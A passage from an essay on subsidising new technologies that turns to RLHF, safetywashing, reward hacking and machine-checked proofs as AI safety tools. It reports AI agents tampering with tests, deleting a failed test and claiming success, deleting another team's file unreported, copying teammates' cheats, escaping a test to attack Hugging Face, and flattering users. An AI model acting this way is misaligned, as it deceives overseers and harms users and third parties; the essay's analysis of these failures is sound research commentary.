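Until then someone has to pay the difference. Summed over every unit from the 1,000th to the 8,600th, the subsidy is about $214,000, or about 2.1 times the $100,000 that 1,000 of the established machines would have cost. (That ratio is the integral of 2*x^(−0.32) − 1 from 1 to 8.6.) After that, buyers choose the new machine without help, and every further unit repays some of the subsidy.

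A private firm will rarely cover this cost, because its rivals also learn from what it produces and can later undercut it. The Danish workshops that shared a blade design were an extreme case of rivals learning from each other.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table, the newcomer's price always starts at twice the incumbent's, but the rate at which each side improves varies. The second column shows how much the incumbent's cost falls while the newcomer's output doubles.

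| Newcomer's fall per doubling | Incumbent's fall over the same time | Doublings to break even | Output at break-even, as a multiple of the start | Subsidy, as a multiple of the incumbent's initial price for the starting output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 3.1 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 5% | 4.0 | 16 | 3.4 |
| 20% | 10% | 5.9 | 59 | 7.6 |
| 20% | 20% | Never | – | No limit |
| 10% | None | 6.6 | 96 | 16 |

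If the incumbent technology improves half as fast as the newcomer, the government's bill for supporting the newcomer more than triples. If both improve equally fast, the newcomer stays twice as expensive however many units the government pays for. Treadle pumps had this problem once cheap Chinese engines arrived, and a safer kind of AI would have it too if it had to match ordinary models whose costs are falling quickly. Wind turbines had weaker competition because steam power stations had largely stopped improving by the 1970s.

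Nobody knows the right number for the first column in advance, and it may change. Neij and Andersen report that the cost per kilowatt of Danish turbines fell by only 5 per cent between 1980 and 1985. Danish output grew in those years from less than a megawatt standing in 1979 to about 700 megawatts in California alone by 1985. If each doubling of output had cut the cost by 20 per cent, four doublings would have cut it by more than half. One likely reason for the small fall is that manufacturers had no need to lower prices while tax credits were paying half of them. Between 1980 and 2000 the cost per kilowatt fell by half. The cost of the electricity fell by 70 per cent, because the turbines also became more efficient. Turbine prices rose in the 2000s as demand and the price of steel went up.

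A learning curve also doesn't prove that production causes the savings, because research, bigger factories and better materials arrive over the same years. If costs would have fallen anyway, a government that buys early pays a higher price and gets little for it.

### Where research goes

The learning curve does not cover research, which a government might also want to redirect. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous modelled the direction of research in a 2012 paper, *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. In their model, the economy makes goods from a clean input and a dirty one, and each researcher chooses to improve whichever will pay better.

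Three things decide which that is. One is a price effect. The less advanced input is scarcer and more expensive, so improving it earns more per unit. The second is a market-size effect, since an improvement is worth more when more people use the input. The third is existing productivity, because researchers build on what is already there, and a given percentage improvement to a better technology is a bigger improvement. In the model, the reward for clean research relative to dirty research is proportional to

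(*p*c/*p*d)^(1/(1−*α*)) × (*L*c/*L*d) × (*A*c/*A*d)

where *p* is the price of each input, *L* the labour that goes into it, *A* its productivity, and *α* the share of machines in production.

The price effect pulls research towards the less advanced technology, and existing productivity pulls it towards the more advanced one. In equilibrium the two effects cancel out, so the direction of research depends on the market-size effect. That effect depends on how easily buyers can switch between the inputs, measured by the elasticity of substitution, *ε*, which is high when a small difference in price makes many buyers switch. Leaving aside progress within the current period, the whole expression reduces to (*A*c/*A*d)^((1−*α*)(*ε*−1)).

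Suppose *α* is one third and clean technology is half as productive as dirty. If *ε* is 3, clean research earns about 40 per cent of what dirty research earns. If *ε* is 10, it earns less than 2 per cent. The dirty technology's lead is therefore harder to overcome when the two are close substitutes, since nearly all buyers choose whichever is cheaper today. But once subsidies have pushed clean technology ahead, the same buying behaviour keeps researchers working on it permanently, so the government can end the subsidies.

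Temporary support doesn't work when the inputs are poor substitutes, which means an *ε* below 1.5 if *α* is one third. In that case, better clean technology makes the economy richer and also raises demand for the dirty input, so pollution keeps growing even if every researcher works on clean technology. Acemoglu and his co-authors also found that the best policy combines a research subsidy with a carbon tax, a result that *Green Biased Technical Change in Terms of Industrial Water Resources* repeats. The tax discourages pollution now, while the subsidy redirects research. They warn against delay, because the dirty technology's lead grows and the subsidy has to last longer.

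### The wind and solar record

The market-size effect fits the history of wind power well. Firms improved their turbines fastest when they had customers, and research contracts without customers produced Growian and the Mod series. Existing productivity also mattered, since the Danes started from Juul's turbine and other countries later started from Danish turbines.

Early leaders set some features of wind turbines for arbitrary reasons. Nearly all large turbines now turn clockwise because Grove-Nielsen wanted his blades to look different from Riisager's and Tvind's. Clancy argues in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that early choices strongly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major technologies tend to appear eventually. The direction of rotation is one such detail. Wind power would surely have arrived without Denmark, though perhaps a decade or more later.

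The idea that researchers steer technology fits the Danish case less well. Danish firms led the world in wind turbine sales between 1985 and 1995 but accounted for only 1.5 per cent of patent applications for wind technology, according to Andersen and Drejer. Using patent counts to find the leading country would therefore have given the wrong answer. Most of the firms' progress came from building and repairing turbines.

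Wind power does not yet show that a short period of support is enough. Denmark stopped subsidising the purchase of turbines after ten years but continued to guarantee the price of their power. In the early 2000s a new government replaced the guarantee with the market price plus a capped premium. Capacity had grown from 500 megawatts in 1993 to over 3,000 in 2004, but Denmark added only 129 megawatts between 2004 and 2008. After a quarter of a century, market demand was still too weak for the industry to grow at home without help. Defenders of the model could fairly answer that fossil fuel producers were not paying the full cost of their pollution, and that existing power stations are hard to undercut.

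Wind also becomes a worse substitute for coal as its share of electricity grows. When turbines supply 2 per cent of a country's electricity, other power stations can easily cover for a calm day. At 50 per cent, the grid needs links to its neighbours, storage or customers who can delay their use. The model assumes a fixed *ε*, but *ε* probably falls as wind's share rises, which would make the last part of the switch from coal the hardest. Even so, wind and solar made up 70 per cent of Denmark's electricity production in 2024, according to the Danish Energy Agency.

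Solar power is a better example of a learning curve than wind. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 20 per cent for each doubling of output over more than four decades, from around $100 a watt in the mid-1970s to well under a dollar. But solar also started much further above the cost of the incumbent technology. On a 20 per cent curve, a technology that starts at twenty times the incumbent's cost needs 13 doublings to match it. The total subsidy is about 5,200 times what the starting output would cost at the incumbent's price, compared with 2.1 times for a technology that starts at double the incumbent's cost.

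Governments could afford this because the starting output was tiny and they did not pay for all of it. Satellites, remote telephone relays and pocket calculators needed small amounts of power where a grid connection was impossible or very expensive. Solar panels were already the cheaper choice for those buyers, who therefore paid for some of the early doublings. Germany's guaranteed prices and China's factories then supported the much larger quantities that followed.

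## Training AI models with human feedback

Danish wind power still depended on public support after a quarter of a century. Researchers worried about the dangers of AI found customers for one of their ideas much faster. In 2017 a few of them published a way to train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. By January 2023 it was part of ChatGPT, which had about 100 million users a month. Researchers still disagree about whether the method's success made AI safer.

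### How the training works

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. With only this training, it makes a poor assistant. If a user asks a question, the model may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

To turn it into an assistant, contractors write good answers to several thousand prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then writes several answers to each of many new prompts, and people rank the answers from best to worst. A separate program, the reward model, learns from these rankings to give any answer a score. The usual method assumes that if answers A and B have scores *r*A and *r*B, the chance that a person prefers A is

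1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

If two answers, A and B, have equal scores, people are equally likely to prefer either one. If A scores one point higher, the prediction is that 73 per cent of people would prefer it, and if A scores two points higher, 88 per cent would. Engineers adjust the reward model until these predictions fit people's rankings as closely as possible.

After that, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a modest number of human rankings can guide a lot of training. Engineers also penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those people have ranked.

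The method suits tasks where people can recognize a good result but can't define one. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers helped them more.

### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI in 2017, wanted a practical way to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that he considered simulating the human judges with a program, but his manager Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him to use real people. Their 2017 paper with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

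Applying the method to language took longer. An early trial in 2017 did not look promising enough to expand, and the team did not finish its first language project until 2019. It then trained models to summarise text, and other OpenAI staff began adapting the method for products.

The result was InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in a paper in early 2022. About 40 contractors supplied the example answers and rankings. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT with human feedback took less than 2 per cent of the computing that OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

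The safety gains were more modest. On tasks where the model had to work only from a given text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3. It wrote about a quarter less toxic text when told to be respectful, but more than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. The training had mainly made the model better at doing what people asked, including when they asked for something harmful.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January it was the fastest-growing consumer application on record. Schumacher's followers had hoped for this kind of market demand. A company paid for the work, its customers used the result daily, and no promoter had to subsidise either. The main competing methods were cheaper ways of getting similar behaviour, such as having the model imitate good examples without a reward model.

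### Would it have happened anyway?

Christiano defended research on human feedback in January 2023, when critics were blaming safety researchers for the AI boom. He argued that human feedback was a basic step that harder methods needed. Debate, for example, has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and it also needs a reward learned from people. He thought the research had little commercial effect because other companies would have adopted the method once they needed it. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language models, would make powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

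Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback, because older chatbots had failed by saying offensive or bizarre things, which the method was good at preventing. Christiano replied that the free chat window mattered more, and that a model trained only on good example conversations would have had much the same effect.

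Two OpenAI models from 2022 offer a partial test. Engineers trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers and text-davinci-003 against a reward model. Christiano called the difference between them "real but modest". But the examples for text-davinci-002 were answers that human reviewers had rated highly, so both models depended on human feedback. Comparing them therefore measures the value of the reward model but not of the ratings. Another commenter pointed out that the two may also have started from different base models.

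Habryka's best evidence was Bing's chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users after Microsoft released it in February 2023, apparently without reward-model training. This evidence is not conclusive either. The chatbot repeated itself in ways that better-trained imitation models did not, so Microsoft may simply have done the imitation training badly.

Christiano's and Habryka's estimates ended up closer than their language suggested. They agreed that $10 billion was 2 to 5 per cent of a year's investment in AI. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up progress by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. If human feedback accounts for half of Habryka's figure, it sped up progress by one or two months. Christiano also suggested that new companies entering the field might matter more than this direct speedup. Habryka worried about new entrants too, because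 he expected Google and Microsoft to be less careful than the specialist laboratories and harder to regulate.

Christiano seems to have underestimated how much the method was worth to companies. But this helps the critics less than they might think, because the more valuable a method is, the sooner somebody else will find it. Habryka replied that in the year and a half after GPT-3, the only other laboratory to build the method for itself was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. DeepMind trained a chatbot this way in 2022, but Geoffrey Irving, who helped lead the project, had worked on human feedback at OpenAI. Companies without former OpenAI staff would probably have needed longer, though perhaps not much longer once chatbots were worth billions.

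The benefit to safety research is just as hard to estimate. Christiano expected debate and similar methods to start working on models of a few billion parameters, but later said he was off by a factor of about a hundred. If the follow-up work had to wait for larger models, inventing human feedback early gave less of a head start than he had hoped. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his early work.

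### Measuring differential progress

Estimates of how many weeks a training method sped up AI progress are guesses about what would have happened without it. It is easier to measure whether the method improves safety more than general capability. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) imagine a researcher who starts from model A and wants a better safety score. Model B scores higher on safety with the same general capability, while model C improves on both. They call C's gain in capability a "capabilities externality" and argue that its effect on overall safety is unclear, because a more capable model can do more harm as well as more good. They advise researchers to measure and report a method's effect on both its safety goal and tests of general capability.

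They give human feedback as an example of a safety goal with this side effect. People prefer smarter answers, so a model that learns their preferences about summaries and code will tend to get smarter. They would rather train models on lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship, than on what users like in a reply.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues tested how far published safety tests had this problem. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, in subjects including school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted total of these scores that varied most between models. This total captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the scores, and they used it as each model's capability score. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test,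 and measured how well the rankings matched, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no relationship.

Scores on two popular tests of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with models' general capabilities. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public vote between two anonymous models. The computing power used to train a model predicted both results about equally well. A company could therefore raise these scores by building a bigger model and advertise the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

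The paper's supporting comparison is a little unfair. Capability tests have an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so MT-Bench's 0.79 looks high even for a capability test. But the 0.68 compares single tests with each other, while the 0.79 compares a test with the combined total, which filters out much of the noise. If the total captures 71 per cent of the variation, a typical capability test should have a correlation of about 0.84 with it (the square root of 0.71). MT-Bench falls slightly short of that and Chatbot Arena well short. Of these two preference tests, MT-Bench measures mostly capability and Chatbot Arena measures a mixture of capability and other things.

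High agreement suggests that a safety property will probably improve anyway as models get bigger, so a funder with limited money should fund something else, even if the property is important. IDE's donors had the same problem in Bangladesh, where some farmers would have bought a treadle pump without the films.

To judge a method, a researcher also needs to know how much safety normally rises with capability. Suppose that, across existing models, safety scores rise 0.75 points for each point of general capability. A method's differential effect is then the safety it adds minus 0.75 times the capability it adds.

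| Method | Gain in capability | Gain in safety | Safety gain expected from capability alone | Differential effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 0 | +8 |
| C | 20 | 18 | 15 | +3 |
| D | 20 | 10 | 15 | −5 |

Method A improves safety nearly twice as much as Method B, but a bigger model would have improved it just as much. Method D raises the safety score, but the model is still less safe than others of its capability. The 0.75 figure is an estimate, and A would score +3 if it were 0.6 and −3 if it were 0.9. B scores +8 in every case, which is a good practical reason to prefer methods that don't change capability.

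InstructGPT shows how Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice can mislead. It did slightly worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, so a researcher following the advice would have found little or no capability externality. Yet the training turned an awkward text predictor into something people would pay for, which is the effect that worried Habryka. General tests measure what a model can do when a researcher prompts it skilfully, while human feedback mostly made it easier for everyone else to get the model to do those things.

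Once nearly every company trains with human feedback, whatever safety it adds becomes part of the normal relation between safety and capability, so later studies won't find that the models using it are unusually safe for their capability. Ren and colleagues' data on 26 chat models can show that preference scores follow capability, but not how safe chatbots would be if nobody had invented the method.

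### Flattery and gaming the reward

Reward models learn to favour the answers people approve of, including some bad ones. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one. By the formula above, the flattering answer scores 0.41 points more. Training the language model then multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.41/*w*), where *w* is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If *w* is 0.1 and the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model gives the flattering one about 98 per cent of the time.

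OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a ChatGPT update after a few days because the model praised almost anything users told it. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users in the trials had liked the update, and the company released it even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. Market pull had made the method successful, but in this case it made the model worse.

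A model can also exploit errors in the reward model itself. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI tested this with one large reward model in place of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its rankings, then trained language models to score well on the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell. Enlarging the small reward models or training them on more rankings delayed the fall.

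By 2026 human raters were giving a smaller share of the feedback. Since late 2022 developers have had other AI models judge many of the answers against written principles, and for tasks such as programming they reward the model when its work passes an automatic check. A model can't flatter an automatic check, but it can trick one, which researchers call reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that write the expected test answers directly into their programs or tamper with the tests.

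Coding agents also misrepresent their success in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions for the research group Transluce and found severe cases in about 2 per cent of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the first broad outside comparison of cheating by AI models. The cheating test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models. Each model works through 25 scenarios, with five attempts at every variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, the user asks the agent to free space in shared file storage. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting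 it.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Four models that anyone can download | Various | 16.6–44.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

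Small differences in the table mean little. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gray Swan publishes its results and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from fully checking the ranking.

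The scores in Gray Swan's test also come from agents that did not see other agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 per cent did when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. About 34 per cent cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. A model with a low score in Gray Swan's test could therefore behave much worse in a team with one member that cheats.

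Another Gray Swan test, in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, bears on the safetywashing problem. Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting these attacks, although they cheat more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models. If this test and the cheating test both measured only general capability, they would rank the models in the same order. At least one of them must measure something that does not come automatically with a better model, so developers can choose whether to work on it.

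The spread in cheating rates is therefore evidence about market pressure. A business that pays for a programming agent loses money when the agent fakes a result, so it has a reason to prefer honest ones. The later versions in the table are consistent with this. Claude Opus's cheating rate fell from 14.1 to 4.1 per cent between versions 5 and 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models all cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But if the pressure were strong, a model that cheats in most of its runs would have struggled to reach the market.

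Buyers may not have known. Most published safety figures came from the developers themselves, and a faked test is easy to miss in a long piece of work. Danish farmers could look up in a magazine which turbines kept breaking down, and manufacturers had to respond. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports Kolter's hope that the tracker will get companies to compete on safety in the same way. If the tracker works, the worst scores should fall quickly over the next few releases. If they stay high, customers probably care more about price and speed. Falling scores would also need checking, since a developer can work on the published measure and neglect the rest, as Indian officials did when they counted stoves instead of meals.

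OpenAI and Anthropic may have cut cheating for reasons other than customer demand. Their own researchers may have cared about it. OpenAI developed training with human feedback and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, so both companies have long had people who work on this kind of failure. They may also have acted because they had been embarrassed. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool the scoring. The table's one set of scores isn't enough to separate these motives from customer demand.

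Even strong demand would address only some of the harm. The agent that deleted another team's file freed up the space its user had asked for. A company that employs both teams will want to prevent such deletions, but if the file had belonged to someone outside the company, the customer might never have noticed.

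## Machine-checked proofs as a safety tool for AI

A coding agent can cheat a test by writing the expected answers into its program, but cheating a proof checker is much harder. A proof checker is a program that rejects a mathematical proof unless every step follows from the ones before. In 2026 Lean, the most popular one among mathematicians, certified AI-written proofs far too long for anyone to read. Some safety researchers hope to use proof checkers to guarantee that AI-written software, and perhaps one day AI systems themselves, will stay within set limits.

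### Why a small checker is enough

A Lean user writes a statement and its proof as computer code. A small component called the kernel then checks the proof against a fixed set of logical rules, so users don't have to trust the proof's author to be careful or honest. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *Lean* (2026) that users can also export a proof and check it with other programs.

Checking is also much quicker than searching. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works, whoever suggested it.

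On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, eight hours every working day, a person would need about 24 years to read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check the proof.

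The Lean community certified the proof the next day, after the checks described in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The theorem statement came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

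Sutherland also confirmed that the proof relied only on the three standard axioms, which are assumptions Lean accepts without proof. Without that check, an AI could assume the hypothesis under another name and prove it in one line. He ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had written the proof. That would be worrying if other people hadn't run their own checks separately.

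The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a flaw that could have let a false proof through, according to the official manual, *The Lean Language Reference* (Lean FRO, 2026). Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people feared an AI agent would exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Lean's developers now compare 36 checkers. Breitner's own checker, which several groups used on the Riemann proof, comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

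### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world. The proposal requires a world model, which describes mathematically the system's surroundings and how they respond to it; a safety specification, which states exactly what counts as acceptable; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

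Suppose an AI system runs the pump that fills a water tank that can hold 100 units. In the world model, the pump adds at most 12 units a minute and nothing else adds water. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The engineers add a switch that turns the pump off whenever the level is above 88.

The proof has two cases. If the level is 88 or lower, a minute of pumping brings it to 100 at most. If the level is above 88, the pump is off and the water can't rise. So a tank that starts at or below 100 never overflows, whatever the AI decides, and nobody has to understand its neural network to prove this.

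The guarantee fails if the model or the specification is wrong. The engineers left rain out of the model, and if rain can add 5 units in a minute, the level can reach 105. An AI that never turned the pump on would meet the specification while the town ran out of water.

Few real systems allow certainty, so the guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Suppose a broken level sensor could defeat the switch, and the chance of this is at most one in a million each minute. Adding up the chances over the 525,600 minutes in a year gives a limit of about 53 per cent, which is too high to reassure many people.

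### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million behind this idea. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the programme's original plan, in which AI models would help experts build a "gatekeeper" that let an AI agent act only when a checker had accepted a proof that its actions were safe enough. Dalrymple argues against relying on tests because, although they can reveal problems, testers can try only a limited number of questions, and finding no failures gives little assurance about the rest.

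He divided the programme into three areas, each meant to answer a common doubt. The first would build tools for writing and checking specifications, because many people thought nobody could define safety in the real world. The second would train AI systems that come with proofs, because such systems might be too weak to compete with ordinary ones. The third would use these systems in places such as electricity grids, because businesses might ignore them even if they worked. The appropriate technology movement would have benefited from taking that last doubt as seriously as he did.

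The first theory grants offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, with 10 to 16 awards expected (Innovate UK Business Connect, *Safeguarded AI*, 2024). ARIA now lists 22 funded projects (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). In April 2025 nine teams began work on applications, two of them led from Oxford (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

The largest award, £18 million, was to go to one non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work. ARIA cancelled it in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been better than he expected. He thought he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because many of the abilities he wanted to pay for would "come online soon by default".

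This is an unusually clear case of a funder asking what would happen without its money and acting on the answer, which promoters of treadle pumps and cookstoves rarely did. Cancelling the award also removed a danger that Dalrymple acknowledged in 2024. He expected that the machine-learning work, if it succeeded, would make AI less prone to accidents but easier to misuse, and he wanted the recipient to keep much of it secret.

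Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. She published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. The £18 million went to the tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple had originally hoped that rival AI developers might agree to use their most powerful systems only behind gatekeepers, if the gatekeepers were ready within 15 years and preserved more than 5 per cent of unrestricted AI's economic value. Ammann now considers a timely agreement less likely, so the programme has dropped that hope and aims to make society harder to attack, beginning with its software.

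ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals on cybersecurity, offered £20 million. Three to six teams would build important software and prove its security properties, and a separate team would try to break it every eight weeks. The first projects were due to start in September, but by November ARIA had not announced the winners. The whole programme ends in December 2027, which leaves about a year to show that the approach works on software people use.

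### Who paid for Lean

Microsoft paid for Lean's early years, after de Moura started the project at Microsoft Research in 2013. It also made small awards to outsiders, including one from Microsoft Research in 2022–23 for Rob Lewis of Brown University to build Lean into a course for computer science students. Mathematicians, many of them volunteers, wrote Mathlib.

In 2023 a non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), took over Lean's development. The Sloan Foundation, one of its funders, explained that such an organisation works on one problem for a few years and then disbands, and it expected a permanent Lean Foundation to follow. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Simons Foundation International gave $5 million. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave another $10 million, split equally between Lean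 FRO and the maintenance of Mathlib (Renaissance Philanthropy, *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*).

AI companies have donated much less. Harmonic, whose model Aristotle uses Lean to check its answers, gave $300,000, and the Simons and Gerko gifts together come to fifty times that. *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* calls Lean the backbone of Harmonic's mission. Some companies help in other ways. Amazon Web Services employs de Moura, who is still Lean's chief architect. Lean is free, so a company can build a business on it without paying for its upkeep, much as the Danish workshops used Tvind's blade design.

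### Why take-up surged after 2024

Lean had existed for a decade before its sudden rise, and the large gifts arrived at about the same time as capable AI models, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone whether donors or AI companies caused the rise. The amount of code is better evidence, because donors could not have paid people to write that much. By Sutherland's count, Alpöge's proof contains 175,187 files, about twenty times as many as Mathlib. Anthropic had earlier generated 13 million lines for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

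AI companies had a strong reason to choose Lean. Training a model on its own attempts requires a way to score them, and human raters are slow and easy to flatter. Lean scores proofs automatically, and it is very hard to make it accept an invalid one. Google DeepMind used this kind of training for the system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple said AI companies were eager for difficult new tasks to train on. He has an interest in saying so, since his own tools would supply such tasks, but the companies' behaviour supports his claim.

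Training can't be the whole explanation. Only about 45 per cent of the 722 mathematical papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, so the company's model found many of its proofs without producing a complete Lean version. The code also helps to convince outsiders, who have no other quick way to judge hundreds of papers from a company with an interest in the result.

Mathematicians' use of machine-checked proofs has also grown with AI. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) says recent advances in AI have made it possible for mathematicians to verify their papers, and he links to instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow. Introducing the post, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said he probably would not have believed it in 2024.

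The mathematicians probably decided which checker the companies used, an ordinary case of path dependence. Other proof assistants exist, but Mathlib gave AI systems a large store of results to build on, and donors funded its maintenance. AI companies would surely have wanted a checker anyway, so the donors' main effect may have been to give everyone a free, open one to share.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues, all mathematicians who work on Lean, welcome AI's help but warn that a rush to convert all of mathematics into code could do "lasting damage". An AI company could report the number of theorems it had converted, as Indian officials reported the number of stoves, while leaving behind a library that nobody could use.

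### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The checker can't verify that a statement means what its author intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard's version looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 makes it false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

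A more common problem in the October papers was Lean code that did not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard found this in about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, or 13 per cent. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a lesser result. OpenAI had never promised that the code would cover every main theorem, and Buzzard expected the proofs to pass the remaining tests. But a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that the whole paper had been checked. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the coded statements matched the originals.

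The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its statement was short and already in Mathlib. The statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The AI company Axiom has proved in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard knew of nobody who had carefully checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false.

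That reassurance does not apply to safety, because an omission from a safety specification makes the proof easier, whereas a mistake in a list of groups usually makes the theorem impossible to prove. For example, the tank's engineers could easily have proved that a pump that never runs causes no overflow.

An AI system that writes its own specification can exploit gaps in it. Suppose a programmer asks for software that sorts lists, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification for every input, so the proof is valid. Someone has to notice that the specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that Axiom's prover translates a researcher's question into Lean before proving it. Someone therefore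 needs to read the translation, even if nobody reads the proof.

### Verified software and verified AI

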